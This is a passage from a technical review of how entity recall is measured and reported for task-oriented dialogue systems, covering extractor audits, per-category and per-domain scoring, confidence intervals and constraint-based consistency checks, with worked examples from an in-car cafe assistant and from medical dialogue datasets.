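Sheikhi and colleagues also found that KQA cannot report that an answer is missing. They built 20,000 cases from a single sentence pattern. For a triple asking who wrote *Game of Thrones*, the text was "George R.R. Martin is not found in the database". The text contains his name but doesn't identify him as the author, so the correct output is that there is no answer. KQA returned an answer every time. Sheikhi and colleagues' own extractor, LLM-KAT, flagged 78.92% of the cases as unanswerable and wrongly extracted an answer from the rest.

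LLM-KAT gives the reply and the incomplete triple to DeepSeek-R1, a large language model with 32 billion parameters. The prompt instructs the model to copy the missing entity word for word, or to output a fixed code if the reply does not contain it. The test cases resemble "I can't find Mill Cafe", and a text search would also fail all of them. Because they cover only one kind of misleading reply, the 21% figure is not an estimate of LLM-KAT's error rate on ordinary replies. The test also doesn't measure how often an extractor misses an entity that is in the reply, which is the error that lowers recall.

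LLM-KAT then scores the copied words by their overlap with the correct entity. "Four miles" shares one of its two words with "4 miles" and scores 50%. "8 Mill Lane" shares two of its three words with "9 Mill Lane" and scores 67%, so a wrong address scores higher than a correct distance. And because the model has to copy its answer from the reply, it cannot answer "Mill Cafe" when the reply says "the one on Mill Lane".

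### Letting a language model interpret the reply

A language model that is given the whole table and allowed to interpret the reply has a better chance of matching phrases like "the one on Mill Lane" and "both cafes". Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) compared this approach with pattern matching in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*. They studied two simulated household robots, each controlled by a language model, that sent each other messages while moving objects around a house. Their main extractor searched the messages for the simulator's code names, such as toy_pineapple_0. As a check, they had GPT-4.1-mini read 60 messages along with the task and a record of what each robot had seen.

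The model judge found 206 mentions, including all 63 that pattern matching found. The gap depended on how the robots wrote. When sending a message used up one of a robot's turns, the patterns caught 73% of the mentions that the judge found. When messages did not use up a turn, the robots mostly wrote in prose, with phrases such as "the lamp", and the patterns caught 15%. A pattern-based extractor would give two equally faithful systems very different recall if one copied its values and the other paraphrased them.

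These messages had no human labels, so 206 may not be the true number. Of the judge's mentions, 168 referred to objects that neither robot had seen, compared with 42 of those found by the patterns. Some of the extra mentions came from the robots' instructions, and it is debatable whether "the lamp" in a plan refers to a particular lamp. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür kept the pattern counts as their main results because they are easier to reproduce and vary less between runs.

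Language models have more trouble when the knowledge base is large. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find the medical terms in hospital discharge summaries and give each one its code in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary.

| Method | Codes that do not exist | Share of mentions found, with the right code |
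|---|---|---|
| Best language model, codes from memory | 10.9% | 55% |
| Best language model, choosing from five candidates | almost none | 25% |
| KIRI, a dictionary-based program | none | 78% |

Across the tests without a candidate list, 11–19% of the codes did not exist in the current US edition. Some were out of date or came from another edition. A shortlist of five codes almost eliminated these errors but cut recall by more than half, perhaps because the right code was often not on the list. Recall was even lower, below 10%, when the models had to give the exact character position of each term.

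These results probably understate what the models can do. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing product, and they relabelled the test set partly with its software, which they acknowledge favours it. Linking a reply to a table of three cafes is also far easier than the task they tested, because the whole table fits in the prompt and a program can check every match against it.

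### Canonical forms or plain text?

Two evaluators can find the same mentions and still report different scores if they compare entities in different forms. Eric and colleagues' system wrote its replies with canonical labels such as "Pizza My Heart address", and a program later replaced them with the real values. Eric and colleagues scored the labels, so an entity's wording did not affect the score.

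Madotto and colleagues compared the values as plain text. They marked the 2017 scores as "not directly comparable" with their own because comparing canonical forms does not test the real values. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2019) made the same objection in *Entity-Consistent End-to-end Task-Oriented Dialogue System with KB Retriever*.

Entity F1 for the same type of model can differ widely between studies. A standard network with attention, a common baseline at the time, scored 30.0 in the 2017 study and 19.9 in the study by Madotto and colleagues, who trained their own version. The matching method is therefore probably not the only cause of the difference.

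Neither plain text nor canonical labels are always the stricter test. Plain text penalises "four miles", but it cannot distinguish "no traffic" on the way to Mill Cafe from "no traffic" on the way to Corner Pizza, whereas canonical labels that include the name of the place can. This weakens one of Qin and colleagues' arguments. After objecting to the comparison with the 2017 system, they note that their system still beat it, by 53.7 to 48.0, and take this as evidence that their method works. That conclusion would be safe only if plain text were always the stricter test.

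Qin and colleagues reran an earlier system and got slightly different results from the published ones, which they attribute to differences in how the two studies split text into words and standardised entities. They also list the attention baseline from *Mem2Seq* at 11.9 overall instead of 19.9, which looks like a copying error because their scores for the three domains match those in *Mem2Seq*.

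Scores from different MultiWOZ scripts can also differ widely. *Alternating Recurrent Dialog Model with Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models* (2019) scored the same human replies with two research groups' scripts. The inform rate was 75.7% with one and 90.0% with the other because the scripts handled train bookings differently. A baseline system scored 82.5% with the more generous script, and comparing that with the 75.7% human score would make the system look better than people. Nekvinda and Dušek later released standard scripts to prevent such mismatches.

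Some replies match no value in either form. Qin and colleagues found a human reply saying that it was not rainy where the table had "sunny". In their weather conversations, a single row supported about 80% of replies, and most of the others matched no row. The share supported by a single row rises to 99% if indirect replies like this one count. Mapping "not rainy" to "sunny" would be lenient, because a cloudy day is not rainy either.

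For a cafe assistant, the sensible compromise is to standardise only differences that would not mislead the driver, such as capital letters, number words and common abbreviations. A linker that turned any address near the words "Mill Cafe" into "Mill Cafe address" would count "8 Mill Lane" as correct even if the cafe were somewhere else. Evaluators should also publish their matching script and use it to re-evaluate older systems instead of copying their scores.

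### Auditing the extractor

Comparing an extractor's output with human labels shows how far the extractor distorts recall. *EMSDialog* (2026) generates artificial ambulance conversations from patient records and measures how many of the medical concepts in each record appear in the conversation. On 43 hand-labelled cases, its extractor had a precision of 74% and a recall of 62%.

The extractor's misses made the conversations look less complete than they were. For the project's own method, recall was 73.7% when measured with the extractor on more than 4,000 conversations, and 82.8% when judged by human experts on the 43 cases. The samples differ, and the experts also accepted concepts with similar meanings, so the extractor's misses may not explain the whole gap. But the experts' figure was higher for all six methods tested, by 6 to 13 points. The method with the lowest recall under the extractor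 ranked fourth under the experts.

An audit starts with a sample of replies from every system in the comparison, because systems write in different styles. Two people label each mention and its record, settle their differences, and compare the result with the extractor's. They then sort the errors by type. *ConstructCIE* (2026), a study of extraction from construction accident reports, uses types that also suit dialogue:

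| Error | Example from the cafe replies |
|---|---|
| too much text | "9 Mill Lane with no traffic" as the address |
| too little text | "Mill Lane" as the address |
| two entities joined | "Mill Cafe, 9 Mill Lane" as the name |
| wrong words | "4 miles" as the address |
| invented | "9 Mill Lane" from a reply that gives no address |

Invented extractions are the most misleading errors because they hide omissions. If the reply leaves out an address, a language model with the table in its prompt can easily copy the address from there. In *ConstructCIE*, inventions made up 87.4% of a small Llama model's errors with one extraction strategy and 28.8% with another. Models trained specifically for the task invented nothing but still got the boundaries wrong. If the extractor has to copy its answers word for word from the reply, a program can catch inventions by checking that the words occur there.

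The audit should also give error rates for each category of entity. Let *r* be the true recall, *s* the share of entities in the replies that the extractor finds, and *f* the share of missing entities that it wrongly counts as present. Then

measured recall = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Suppose a system includes 90% of the expected entities in every category:

| Category | True recall | s | f | Measured recall |
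|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 90% | 98% | 2% | 88% |
| Address | 90% | 95% | 5% | 86% |
| Distance | 90% | 60% | 0% | 54% |

An extractor that cannot recognize "four miles" makes the system seem bad at distances. The evaluator can correct the score by solving for the true recall, *r* = (measured recall − *f*) / (*s* − *f*), where *s* is the share of stated entities that the extractor finds and *f* is the share of unstated entities that it wrongly reports. This correction also magnifies any error in *s* and *f*, so it is better to fix the extractor.

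The formula assumes that the expected set comes from the table or from hand labels. If the same extractor also builds the expected set from a person's reply and misses "four miles", the set won't include the distance, and recall won't measure whether the system gave it.

Rare categories need extra labelling. If the extractor finds 80% of a category's mentions in a sample of 50, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. With 200 mentions, it is between 5 and 6 points.

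## Calculating recall for each category

Once an evaluator has an expected set for each reply and an extractor that finds the entities in the reply, they can calculate recall by counting. Most published evaluations report one recall figure for all entities combined. That figure depends on which kinds of entity the test set contains, because a dialogue system that is good with names can be poor with addresses.

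### Scoring one reply

Let *E* be the expected set for a reply and *R* the set of entities that the extractor finds in it. Then

entity recall = |R ∩ E| / |E|

entity precision = |R ∩ E| / |R|

entity F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × |R ∩ E| / (|R| + |E|)

For the driver in the cafe example, *E* is {Mill Cafe, 9 Mill Lane}.

| Reply | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
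| "Mill Cafe." | 1/2 = 50% | 1/1 = 100% | 67% |
| "Mill Cafe is 4 miles away with no traffic, at 9 Mill Lane." | 2/2 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% | 67% |
| "Mill Cafe, at 14 Dock Street." | 1/2 = 50% | 1/2 = 50% | 50% |

The reply "Mill Cafe." has the same F1 as the long reply, although only the long reply gives the driver the address. The long reply loses precision because it includes the distance and the traffic report, which are true of Mill Cafe but outside the expected set. F1 therefore penalizes leaving out the address no more than adding two harmless details.

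### Scoring 200 replies

For a whole test set, evaluators usually add up the counts before dividing:

pooled recall = Σ |Rᵢ ∩ Eᵢ| / Σ |Eᵢ|

The sums run over all the replies. Pooled precision has Σ |Rᵢ| as its denominator instead. Recall for one category uses the same formula but counts only the entities in that category.

Suppose that an in-car assistant gives 200 replies, with these results:

| Category | Found | Expected | Recall |
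|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 190 | 200 | 95% |
| Address | 52 | 80 | 65% |
| Distance | 108 | 120 | 90% |
| Traffic | 70 | 100 | 70% |
| All | 420 | 500 | 84% |

The pooled recall, or micro-average, is 84%. The mean of the four category scores, or macro-average, is 80%. Both averages look respectable even though more than a third of the addresses that drivers needed are missing.

The pooled figure also changes with the mix of questions. If the same assistant had been asked for 200 addresses instead of 80 and still got 65% right, it would have found 498 of 620 entities, and its pooled recall would have dropped to 80%. Averaging over categories avoids this but gives a rare category as much weight as a common one. If there were only five expected addresses, finding one more would raise the average over the four categories by 5 points.

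Precision by category takes more work to calculate, because the evaluator has to assign a category to every entity in the reply, including invented ones such as "Bluebird Cafe".

### How much of a score is chance

Eighty addresses are a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a range of plausible values for the true recall:

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

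Here *p* is the measured recall, *n* is the number of expected entities, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For addresses, with *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 80, the interval runs from 54% to 75%. The interval is 60% to 78% for traffic reports and 91% to 97% for names. The evaluator can be confident that the assistant's recall is higher for names than for addresses, but not that it is higher for traffic reports than for addresses.

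A simpler formula, *p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives nearly the same interval for the addresses but is unreliable near 0% and 100%. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited AI scribes, programs that write a clinician's notes from a consultation. An independent clinician reviewed 12 of the errors recorded in the audit and agreed with all 12. The simple formula would put the interval at exactly 100%, showing no uncertainty despite the small sample, whereas the Wilson interval is 75.8% to 100%.

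Both formulas assume that the entities are independent of each other, and those in one conversation rarely are. An assistant that picks the wrong cafe in its second reply will probably give that cafe's address in the second reply and its distance in the third. Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent observations the sample is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

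Here *m* is the number of expected entities per conversation and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes within a conversation. If the 80 addresses came from 20 conversations with four each, and *ρ* were 0.5, they would be equivalent to 80 / 2.5 = 32 independent addresses, and the interval would widen to between 48% and 79%.

The effect can be this large in real data. Of 5,898 suspected errors in the scribes' notes, Fox and colleagues confirmed 618, or 10.5%. The interval was 9.7% to 11.3% when they treated the suspected errors as independent and 8.9% to 12.1% when they did not. The second interval is twice as wide, as it would be with a quarter of the sample.

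Evaluators do not have to estimate *ρ*. They can resample whole conversations, a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw conversations at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original.
2. Keep every reply in each conversation drawn, and calculate recall for each category.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

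Dokme and Heck (2026) used dialogue-level bootstrap intervals of this kind on MultiWOZ in *Lost with a Map*, a study of how language models track a user's changing wishes. To compare two systems, the evaluator resamples the same conversations for both and computes an interval for the difference in recall. The bootstrap fails when a system has found every expected entity in a category, because every resample then gives 100% recall. The Wilson formula is better in that case, and the number of conversations is the cautious choice for *n*.

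### A failing domain inside an average

In *Mem2Seq*, Madotto and colleagues stored the conversation and the table in a memory that their model read before choosing each word. They tested versions that read the memory once, three times and six times, calling each reading a "hop". The table gives entity F1 on the in-car data:

| Version | All | Scheduling | Weather | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
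| One hop | 32.4 | 39.8 | 33.6 | 24.6 |
| Three hops | 33.4 | 49.3 | 32.8 | 20.0 |
| Six hops | 23.6 | 34.3 | 33.0 | 4.4 |

The six-hop version does as well as the others on weather but almost completely fails on navigation. The overall scores don't show this, because they only make it look somewhat worse in general. The average of its scores in the three domains, 23.9, doesn't show it either.

The three-hop version has the best overall score, but its lead comes entirely from scheduling. The one-hop version scores higher on weather and navigation, so a company building a navigation assistant would do better with one hop.

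The cause of the collapse is unclear. On a set of restaurant conversations, the six-hop version scored about the same as the one-hop version (72.8 against 72.9). Madotto and colleagues chose the settings for the in-car models by BLEU, which gives little weight to entities, so they may have picked a version that wrote passable sentences but named the wrong places. The in-car test set also has only 304 conversations across all three domains.

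A later system by Qin and colleagues, which first picks one row of the table, reached an overall F1 of 53.7, 20 points above three-hop Mem2Seq. The gain was 35 points on navigation, 19 on weather and only 6 on scheduling. In the navigation data, 95% of replies are supported by a single row, which fits the idea that choosing the row was the main difficulty.

Results for language models also vary by domain. *clem:todd* (2025), a benchmark for task-oriented systems, measures how often a system completes a booking. In one design, Llama-3.1-8B completed 58% of the tasks that covered two domains. It completed 80% of those with a restaurant and a hotel, but only 50% of those with a hotel and a train and 45% of those with a train and a restaurant.

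### Medical consultations scored by category

A domain score shows which subject a system struggles with, but not whether it leaves out names, times or addresses. *MedDG*, the collection of 17,864 online gastroenterology consultations, reports a score for each category of entity. The consultations mention the 160 standard entities 217,205 times, and Liu and colleagues sorted these entities into five categories. They then trained models to predict, from the conversation so far, which entities the doctor would mention next. The models made a separate yes-or-no decision about each entity.

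The best predictor had an overall F1 of 29.8. Zhao, Hu and colleagues later scored written replies on the same data by category in *Medical Dialogue Response Generation with Pivotal Information Recalling* (2022). Their system looks up related medical entities and summarises the key parts of the conversation before it replies. Its overall F1 was 22.7.

| Category | Possible entities | Share of all mentions | F1, best predictor | F1, written replies |
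|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute (such as duration) | 4 | 6.4% | 49.4 | 41.3 |
| Disease | 12 | 13.7% | 33.3 | 26.3 |
| Examination | 20 | 7.9% | 27.6 | 21.3 |
| Symptom | 62 | 55.2% | 26.4 | 17.5 |
| Medicine | 62 | 16.8% | 21.4 | 14.4 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that attributes are easier because doctors mention them in fairly fixed patterns. When a patient describes a symptom, the doctor usually asks how long it has lasted or how bad the pain is. The other categories contain more entities and require more medical knowledge, and doctors differ in how they reach a diagnosis.

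The table supports this explanation because F1 falls steadily as the number of possible entities rises. Symptoms and medicines each have 62 possible entities, but symptoms appear more than three times as often, so the models had more examples of them to learn from.

A system can score low on medicines without being unfaithful, because the models aren't told what the doctor will prescribe and have to guess. Omeprazole and rabeprazole, two of the most common medicines in the data, both reduce stomach acid, but a system that suggests one when the doctor chose the other scores zero for that entity. *MedDG* scores therefore measure agreement with one doctor more than they measure whether a reply uses supplied facts.

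The categories also differ in how well they separate good systems from bad. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, a basic network with no medical knowledge scored 39.5 on attributes, close to their own system's 41.3. On diseases, the basic network scored 9.6 and their system scored 26.3.

They also tested DialoGPT, a language model trained on online chat, with and without a list of predicted entities. The list raised overall F1 from 12.2 to 17.6. F1 rose from 10.0 to 18.0 for diseases and from 10.4 to 20.3 for examinations, but it fell from 40.9 to 36.6 for attributes and stayed at 9.4 for medicines. The overall gain would therefore mislead anyone hoping for better advice about medicines.

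### What F1 blurs

Liu and colleagues also tested whether predicting the entities first improves the replies themselves. With their best reply-writing model, it raised entity recall from 11.6% to 28.6% and precision only from 10.9% to 13.8%. The two figures together reveal something that F1 does not. With pooled scores, the found entities cancel out:

recall / precision = entities in the replies / entities expected

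This ratio was 1.06 without the predictions, so the replies contained about as many entities as the doctors' own. It was 2.07 with the predictions, so some of the gain in recall came from naming twice as many entities. In two of the other five models tested, precision fell slightly while recall more than doubled.

Two of the systems in the study had almost the same F1 and behaved very differently:

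| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Entities per expected entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 36.3% | 11.4% | 17.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-2 | 20.8% | 14.5% | 17.1 | 1.4 |

The retrieval system reuses a real doctor's message from the training data, choosing one that covers all the predicted entities. These messages contain many entities, so the system includes more of the expected ones but also more that don't belong.

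Three annotators rated replies from five systems in 100 conversations and gave the retrieval system the highest marks for fluency, relevance and expertise. It scored 4.29 out of 5 for expertise, compared with 3.55 for the model with the highest F1. The retrieved sentences also had the advantage of being a doctor's own words, so these ratings do not prove that people prefer high recall.

Most category scores are F1 scores, which give a useful lower limit on recall but no useful upper limit. If F1 is *F*, recall is at least *F* / (2 − *F*), its value when precision is perfect. The F1 of 21.4 for medicines therefore means a recall of at least 12%, and the 49.4 for attributes means a recall of at least 33%. The published F1 scores are not enough to work out how many of the expected medicines the predictor missed.

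*Enhancing Medical Dialogue Generation through Knowledge Refinement and Dynamic Prompt Adjustment* (2025) has this problem with a large language model. On *MedDG*, GPT-4o had an entity F1 of 13.2, compared with 22.7 for the study's own system, which the researchers trained on the consultations. The researchers attribute GPT-4o's low score to its long answers, which contain irrelevant material. If they are right, GPT-4o's precision is low, but its recall may be good. The study doesn't report precision, recall or scores by category.

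Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MedKP*, do publish recall and precision, each calculated in two ways. One pools all the entities. The other appears to score each reply and then average the replies, which prevents long replies full of entities from dominating. The method matters when they compare their system with DFMed, an earlier one:

| Measure on *MedDG* | DFMed | MedKP |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, pooled | 24.1 | 28.1 |
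| Recall, averaged over replies | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| Precision, pooled | 32.5 | 29.6 |
| Precision, averaged over replies | 26.1 | 35.1 |
| F1, pooled | 27.7 | 28.9 |
| F1, averaged over replies | 24.8 | 31.4 |

MedKP has better recall by either method, but its precision is worse than DFMed's when pooled and better when averaged. DFMed may have written more replies with no medical entities, which would score zero in the average but add nothing to the pooled count of wrong entities. MedKP's lead in F1 is 1 point or 7 points, depending on the method.

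Wu and colleagues focused on turns in which the doctor mentioned at least one medical entity. Leaving out the other turns does not affect pooled recall, since they have no expected entities, but it raises precision, because any entity a system mentions in them counts as wrong. This is probably one reason Wu and colleagues report a precision of 29.2% for GPT-2, while Liu and colleagues report 7.3%. The two recall figures, 14.3% and 12.2%, are much closer.

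Recall also matters because users can't easily spot what is missing. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, prioritizes recall over precision for this reason. A clinician can see a wrong statement and delete it, but has to remember the consultation to notice an omission. This argument is stronger for some dialogues than for others. A driver who asked for an address will notice that it is missing, but a patient may not know that a medicine has an interaction.

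Omission may also be the more common error when a model lists many items. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) asked language models to list a patient's current medicines from health records in several formats. Average precision was at least as high as average recall in all 20 combinations of model and format. The smaller models' recall levelled off at around 7–10 medicines, while Llama-3.3-70B remained nearly perfect. Omitted names also tended to be longer. For one small model, 37% of the names it left out had more than 50 characters, compared with 22% of those it included. An evaluator who finds low recall in a category can check list length and name length before concluding that the model handles the whole category badly.

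### Studies that publish recall by category

The medical and in-car studies give F1 for each category or domain, but those that publish recall give it only for all entities together. Researchers could easily add recall for each category, since they already need its found and expected counts to calculate F1.

Recent work on related tasks does report these counts. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, had ten pharmacists wear camera glasses while they interviewed simulated patients about their medicines. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then filled in a form for each of 100 test interviews, once from the sound alone and once from the video with sound. The table shows how many entries matched those written by pharmacists:

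| Field | Sound only | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|
| Patient details | 272/300 (91%) | 288/300 (96%) |
| Medicine name | 297/372 (80%) | 363/372 (98%) |
| Strength and form | 105/372 (28%) | 362/372 (97%) |
| Dosing directions | 339/372 (91%) | 369/372 (99%) |
| Reason for taking it | 368/372 (99%) | 368/372 (99%) |
| Clinical notes | 369/372 (99%) | 364/372 (98%) |
| All | 1,750/2,160 (81%) | 2,114/2,160 (98%) |

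With sound only, pooled recall is 81%, but recall for the strength and form of the medicine is only 28%. That field accounts for 267 of the 410 errors. Averaging recall across the six fields also gives 81%, because the fields are nearly equal in size.

Many of the missing strengths were printed on the packet but never said aloud, so the model could not have known them from the audio. Low recall can mean that the model dropped a fact or that it never received one. In a dialogue system, the evaluator can distinguish these cases by also calculating recall over only the expected entities that the database query returned. If the assistant gives 52 of 80 expected addresses but the query returned only 60 of them, the query missed 20 and the assistant left out 8.

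The scores also varied by speaker. Even with video, accuracy on medicine names ranged from 89% to 100% across the ten pharmacists. When a few people supply many of the test conversations, the evaluator should resample by speaker as well as by conversation.

*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tests whether language models can recover details such as booking times from stored MultiWOZ conversations, and reports results for each type of detail. Given the original conversation, three models recovered 46%, 68% and 97% of the values. The best, a version of Claude Opus, recovered every value for most types. The test measures memory, not replies, but it also targets specific values that a program can check.

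### Choosing the categories

A domain is the subject of a conversation, and a category is a kind of entity. In a navigation conversation that Madotto and colleagues print, a driver asks for the address of Palo Alto Cafe. One baseline system gives 329 El Camino Real, which belongs to a hotel in the same table, along with the wrong distance and traffic report. Another gives the right distance and the wrong traffic report, but no address. Scores by category would show that neither system gave the right address or traffic report and that only the second gave the right distance, while scores by domain would show only that both navigation replies were poor.

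Some categories occur in more than one domain. Suppose an assistant gives 90 of 100 appointment dates correctly but only 30 of 50 forecast dates. Its overall recall for dates is 80%, but its recall is 90% in scheduling and 60% in weather. Where there are enough examples, the evaluator should report recall for each category within each domain.

How often entities occur limits how finely the evaluator can divide them into categories. If the true recall is about 65%, measuring it to within 10 points takes roughly 90 independent entities, and measuring it to within 5 points takes about 350. The evaluator can merge rare categories that fail in similar ways, such as street names and postcodes, or write extra test conversations for them.

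The number of possible values matters because a system can be right by luck. In an example table from Qin and colleagues, eight places have eight different addresses but only four different traffic reports, each of which appears twice. A system that picked values at random from the correct column would be right 12.5% of the time for addresses and 25% for traffic. A simple correction removes the effect of guessing:

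corrected recall = (recall − g) / (1 − g)

Here *g* is the chance of guessing correctly. If the assistant with 200 replies had answered from tables like this one, its 65% for addresses and its 70% for traffic would both be 60% after the correction. The correction assumes that the assistant always states some value. It lowers the score too much if many of the errors are omissions, because a system that leaves out the address has no chance of guessing it. Categories with few possible values, such as traffic reports and yes/no facts, should still be scored separately from names and addresses, because lucky guesses would raise the combined score.

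Some rare categories should be scored separately because errors in them can cause harm. Fox and colleagues found that errors in the scribes they audited were concentrated in allergies and medicines, among other places. A consultation may mention one allergy and a dozen symptoms, so a combined score would barely change if the system omitted every allergy. With an in-car assistant, a missing distance is usually only an inconvenience, but a wrong address sends the driver to the wrong place.

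The evaluator should choose the categories before seeing any scores. With 20 independent categories, there is about a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true recall. Anyone who divides the entities in enough ways will eventually find a category where recall seems very low or a new system seems to beat the old one.

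## Errors that entity recall misses, and the checks that find them

A driver asks for the addresses of both coffee shops, and the assistant replies, "Harbour Cafe is at 9 Mill Lane, and Mill Cafe is at 14 Dock Street." The reply swaps the two addresses, but it contains all four expected entities and no others, so its entity recall, precision and F1 are all 100%.

Entity recall only checks whether each entity appears in the reply, so it also misses errors in what the reply says about those entities.

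### Wrong replies with perfect recall

In the examples below, the driver has asked for a coffee shop with no traffic on the way and for its address. The expected set is {Mill Cafe, 9 Mill Lane}, and every reply has 100% recall.

| Error | Reply | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "Mill Cafe, at 9 Mill Lane, is next door to Bluebird Cafe." | 67% |
| Wrong count | "I found three cafes, and the best is Mill Cafe, at 9 Mill Lane." | 100% |
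| False denial | "There is no Mill Cafe at 9 Mill Lane." | 100% |
| Contradiction of an earlier turn | "Mill Cafe, at 9 Mill Lane, is the pizza place you asked for." | 67% |
| Wrong calculation | "Mill Cafe, at 9 Mill Lane, is the nearest place to you." | 100% |

The last reply is wrong because Corner Pizza is only a mile away, an error the assistant can discover only by comparing the distances. Precision falls for two of the replies, but by no more than it would for a true extra detail.

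A false denial may also name no entities, such as "There are no coffee shops on a clear road." Its recall is 0% if the expected entities come from the table, but entity recall misses the error if they come from a person's reply that names no cafe. It missed MAKER's false claim about British restaurants in the same way.

An evaluator can catch wrong pairings by counting pairs instead of single entities. The driver who asked about both coffee shops needed two pairs, (Harbour Cafe, 14 Dock Street) and (Mill Cafe, 9 Mill Lane). The reply contains neither, so its pair recall is 0%. Counting pairs requires the extractor to match each address to its cafe, which is easy in "Harbour Cafe is at 9 Mill Lane" and harder in "the first one is on Mill Lane".

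Chen, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality for Dialogue Response Generation via Graph-Based Augmentation*, show that entity scores and accuracy can move in opposite directions. They gave the language model Flan-T5-Large facts from a knowledge graph and replaced the pronouns in the conversation with names. On *OpenDialKG*, the share of the model's checkable claims that were right rose from 67.8% to 74.3%, while its entity F1 against the human replies fell from 16.4 to 15.0. They suggest as possible reasons that some human replies contain no clear answer and that two sentences with the same entities can mean opposite things, but they don't measure how much each contributes.

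### Checking a conversation with constraints

Labruna and colleagues, who described the assistant that offered Beirut to a user looking for Spanish food, treat a conversation as a puzzle with a limited number of correct solutions. Their check has four steps:

1. **Find the variables.** Every phrase that gives a value from the table or a number of rows becomes a variable. The Beirut conversation has eleven, including the user's "Spanish" and the assistant's "three".
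2. **Write the constraints.** Six general patterns turn the sentences into rules about which values can fill each variable.
3. **Solve the puzzle.** A program called a constraint solver finds the combinations of values that satisfy all the rules, given the table.
4. **Compare.** If the conversation's own values match one of these solutions, it is consistent. Otherwise the program finds the most similar solution and reports the differences as errors.

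In the Beirut conversation, three changes are enough. "Three" Spanish restaurants becomes "two", "Lebanese" becomes "Spanish", and "Beirut" becomes "Taberna", the cheap Spanish restaurant in the table.

The six patterns look like this when applied to the cafe table:

| Constraint | Sentence with gaps | What fits |
|---|---|---|
| Right kind of value | "It is at ___." | an address, but not a distance |
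| Same value | "I'd like ___." "Here is a ___ shop." | "coffee" in both gaps |
| Different values | "Would you like ___ or ___?" | two different values |
| No matching row | "There is no ___ place with heavy traffic." | pizza |
| At least one matching row | "There is a ___ place with no traffic." | coffee or pizza |
| Exact number of rows | "There are ___ coffee shops." | two |

The last three rules catch false denials and wrong counts, and the same-value rule catches contradictions of earlier turns. A wrong pairing should break the rule requiring at least one matching row, since no row contains both Harbour Cafe and 9 Mill Lane. But the automatic version of the check kept only areas, cuisines and prices, so it would have missed a wrong address.

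Labruna and colleagues tested the check on 108 pairs, each with a MultiWOZ conversation and a table. In half the pairs the conversation agreed with the table, and in the rest the researchers changed values at random to make them disagree.

| Source of the variables | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Human annotations, whole conversation | 91.6% |
| Human annotations, one turn at a time | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 75.9% |
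| Random guessing | 50.0% |

Checking one turn at a time lowers the score by 13 points because some errors are visible only across turns. Replacing the human annotations with GPT-4o's lowers the score by 16 points, which the researchers attribute mainly to mistakes in finding the variables.

The 91.6% may be too high because the solver helped choose the "consistent" conversations it was later tested on. About 10% of the original conversations were inconsistent because of annotation errors, and the researchers used the solver to help remove them. The sample is also small. The automatic version was right on 82 of the 108 pairs, which gives a 95% interval of 67% to 83%.

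Accuracy on a test with equal numbers of good and bad conversations is also a poor guide to false alarms in normal use. Suppose one conversation in ten contains an error and the automatic check is wrong equally often on good and bad conversations. It would then wrongly flag about 22% of all conversations and correctly flag about 8%, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

### The refilling test and its ceiling

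Labruna and colleagues also used the solver to test language models. They took 950 MultiWOZ conversations and replaced every value in the user's and assistant's lines with a gap, making 9,281 gaps in all. Each model received a conversation and a table and had to fill the gaps. The researchers compared its answers with the most similar valid solution.

| Method | Values right | Conversations entirely right |
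|---|---|---|
| Most common value of the right kind | 23% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 14% |
| o1 | 42% | 14% |

The rule requiring exact counts was the hardest to meet. When the researchers dropped it, the share of entirely correct conversations rose to 21% and the share of correct values to 48%, a bigger gain than from dropping any other single rule. This makes sense because a model has to count the matching rows instead of copying a cell.

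But Labruna and Magnini (2024) published the same two figures in *Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction*, for GPT-3.5 on only 131 conversations. The figures for dropping all three table rules, 23% and 56%, are also the same in both papers. The later paper may have reused the earlier results, so it is unclear whether the finding about counts holds for the newer models and the larger test.

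The 23% is also a sign that the table was not always the models' main problem. With all three table rules gone, no conversation could contain a wrong row count or a denial of an existing row, yet more than three-quarters still failed.

Masking the user's lines probably explains part of this. In one example from the 2026 study, the user asks for "___ food in any area" and the assistant replies that there are no "___ restaurants in the area". A real assistant would know which cuisine the user asked for, but the prompt limited the models to information from the table. The table lists two restaurants, both Italian, so the denial is true only for a cuisine that isn't in the table. A model that followed the prompt had to write that there were no Italian restaurants, and the solver then marked it wrong.

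Some conversations may have had no valid solution. The 2026 paper groups its 950 conversations by number of solutions, but the groups add up to only 744 conversations and 6,405 gaps, and the paper doesn't explain the other 206 conversations. The 2024 paper lists 56 of its 131 conversations as having no solution, and GPT-3.5 scored zero on all of them. GPT-3.5 got 15% of all the conversations entirely right, but 27% of those that had a solution.

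If the missing 206 conversations also had no solution and scored zero, the highest possible score was 78% for whole conversations and 69% for values. GPT-4o's results would then be:

| Measure | All 950 conversations | 744 with a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Values right | 41% | 59% |
| Conversations entirely right | 14% | 18% |
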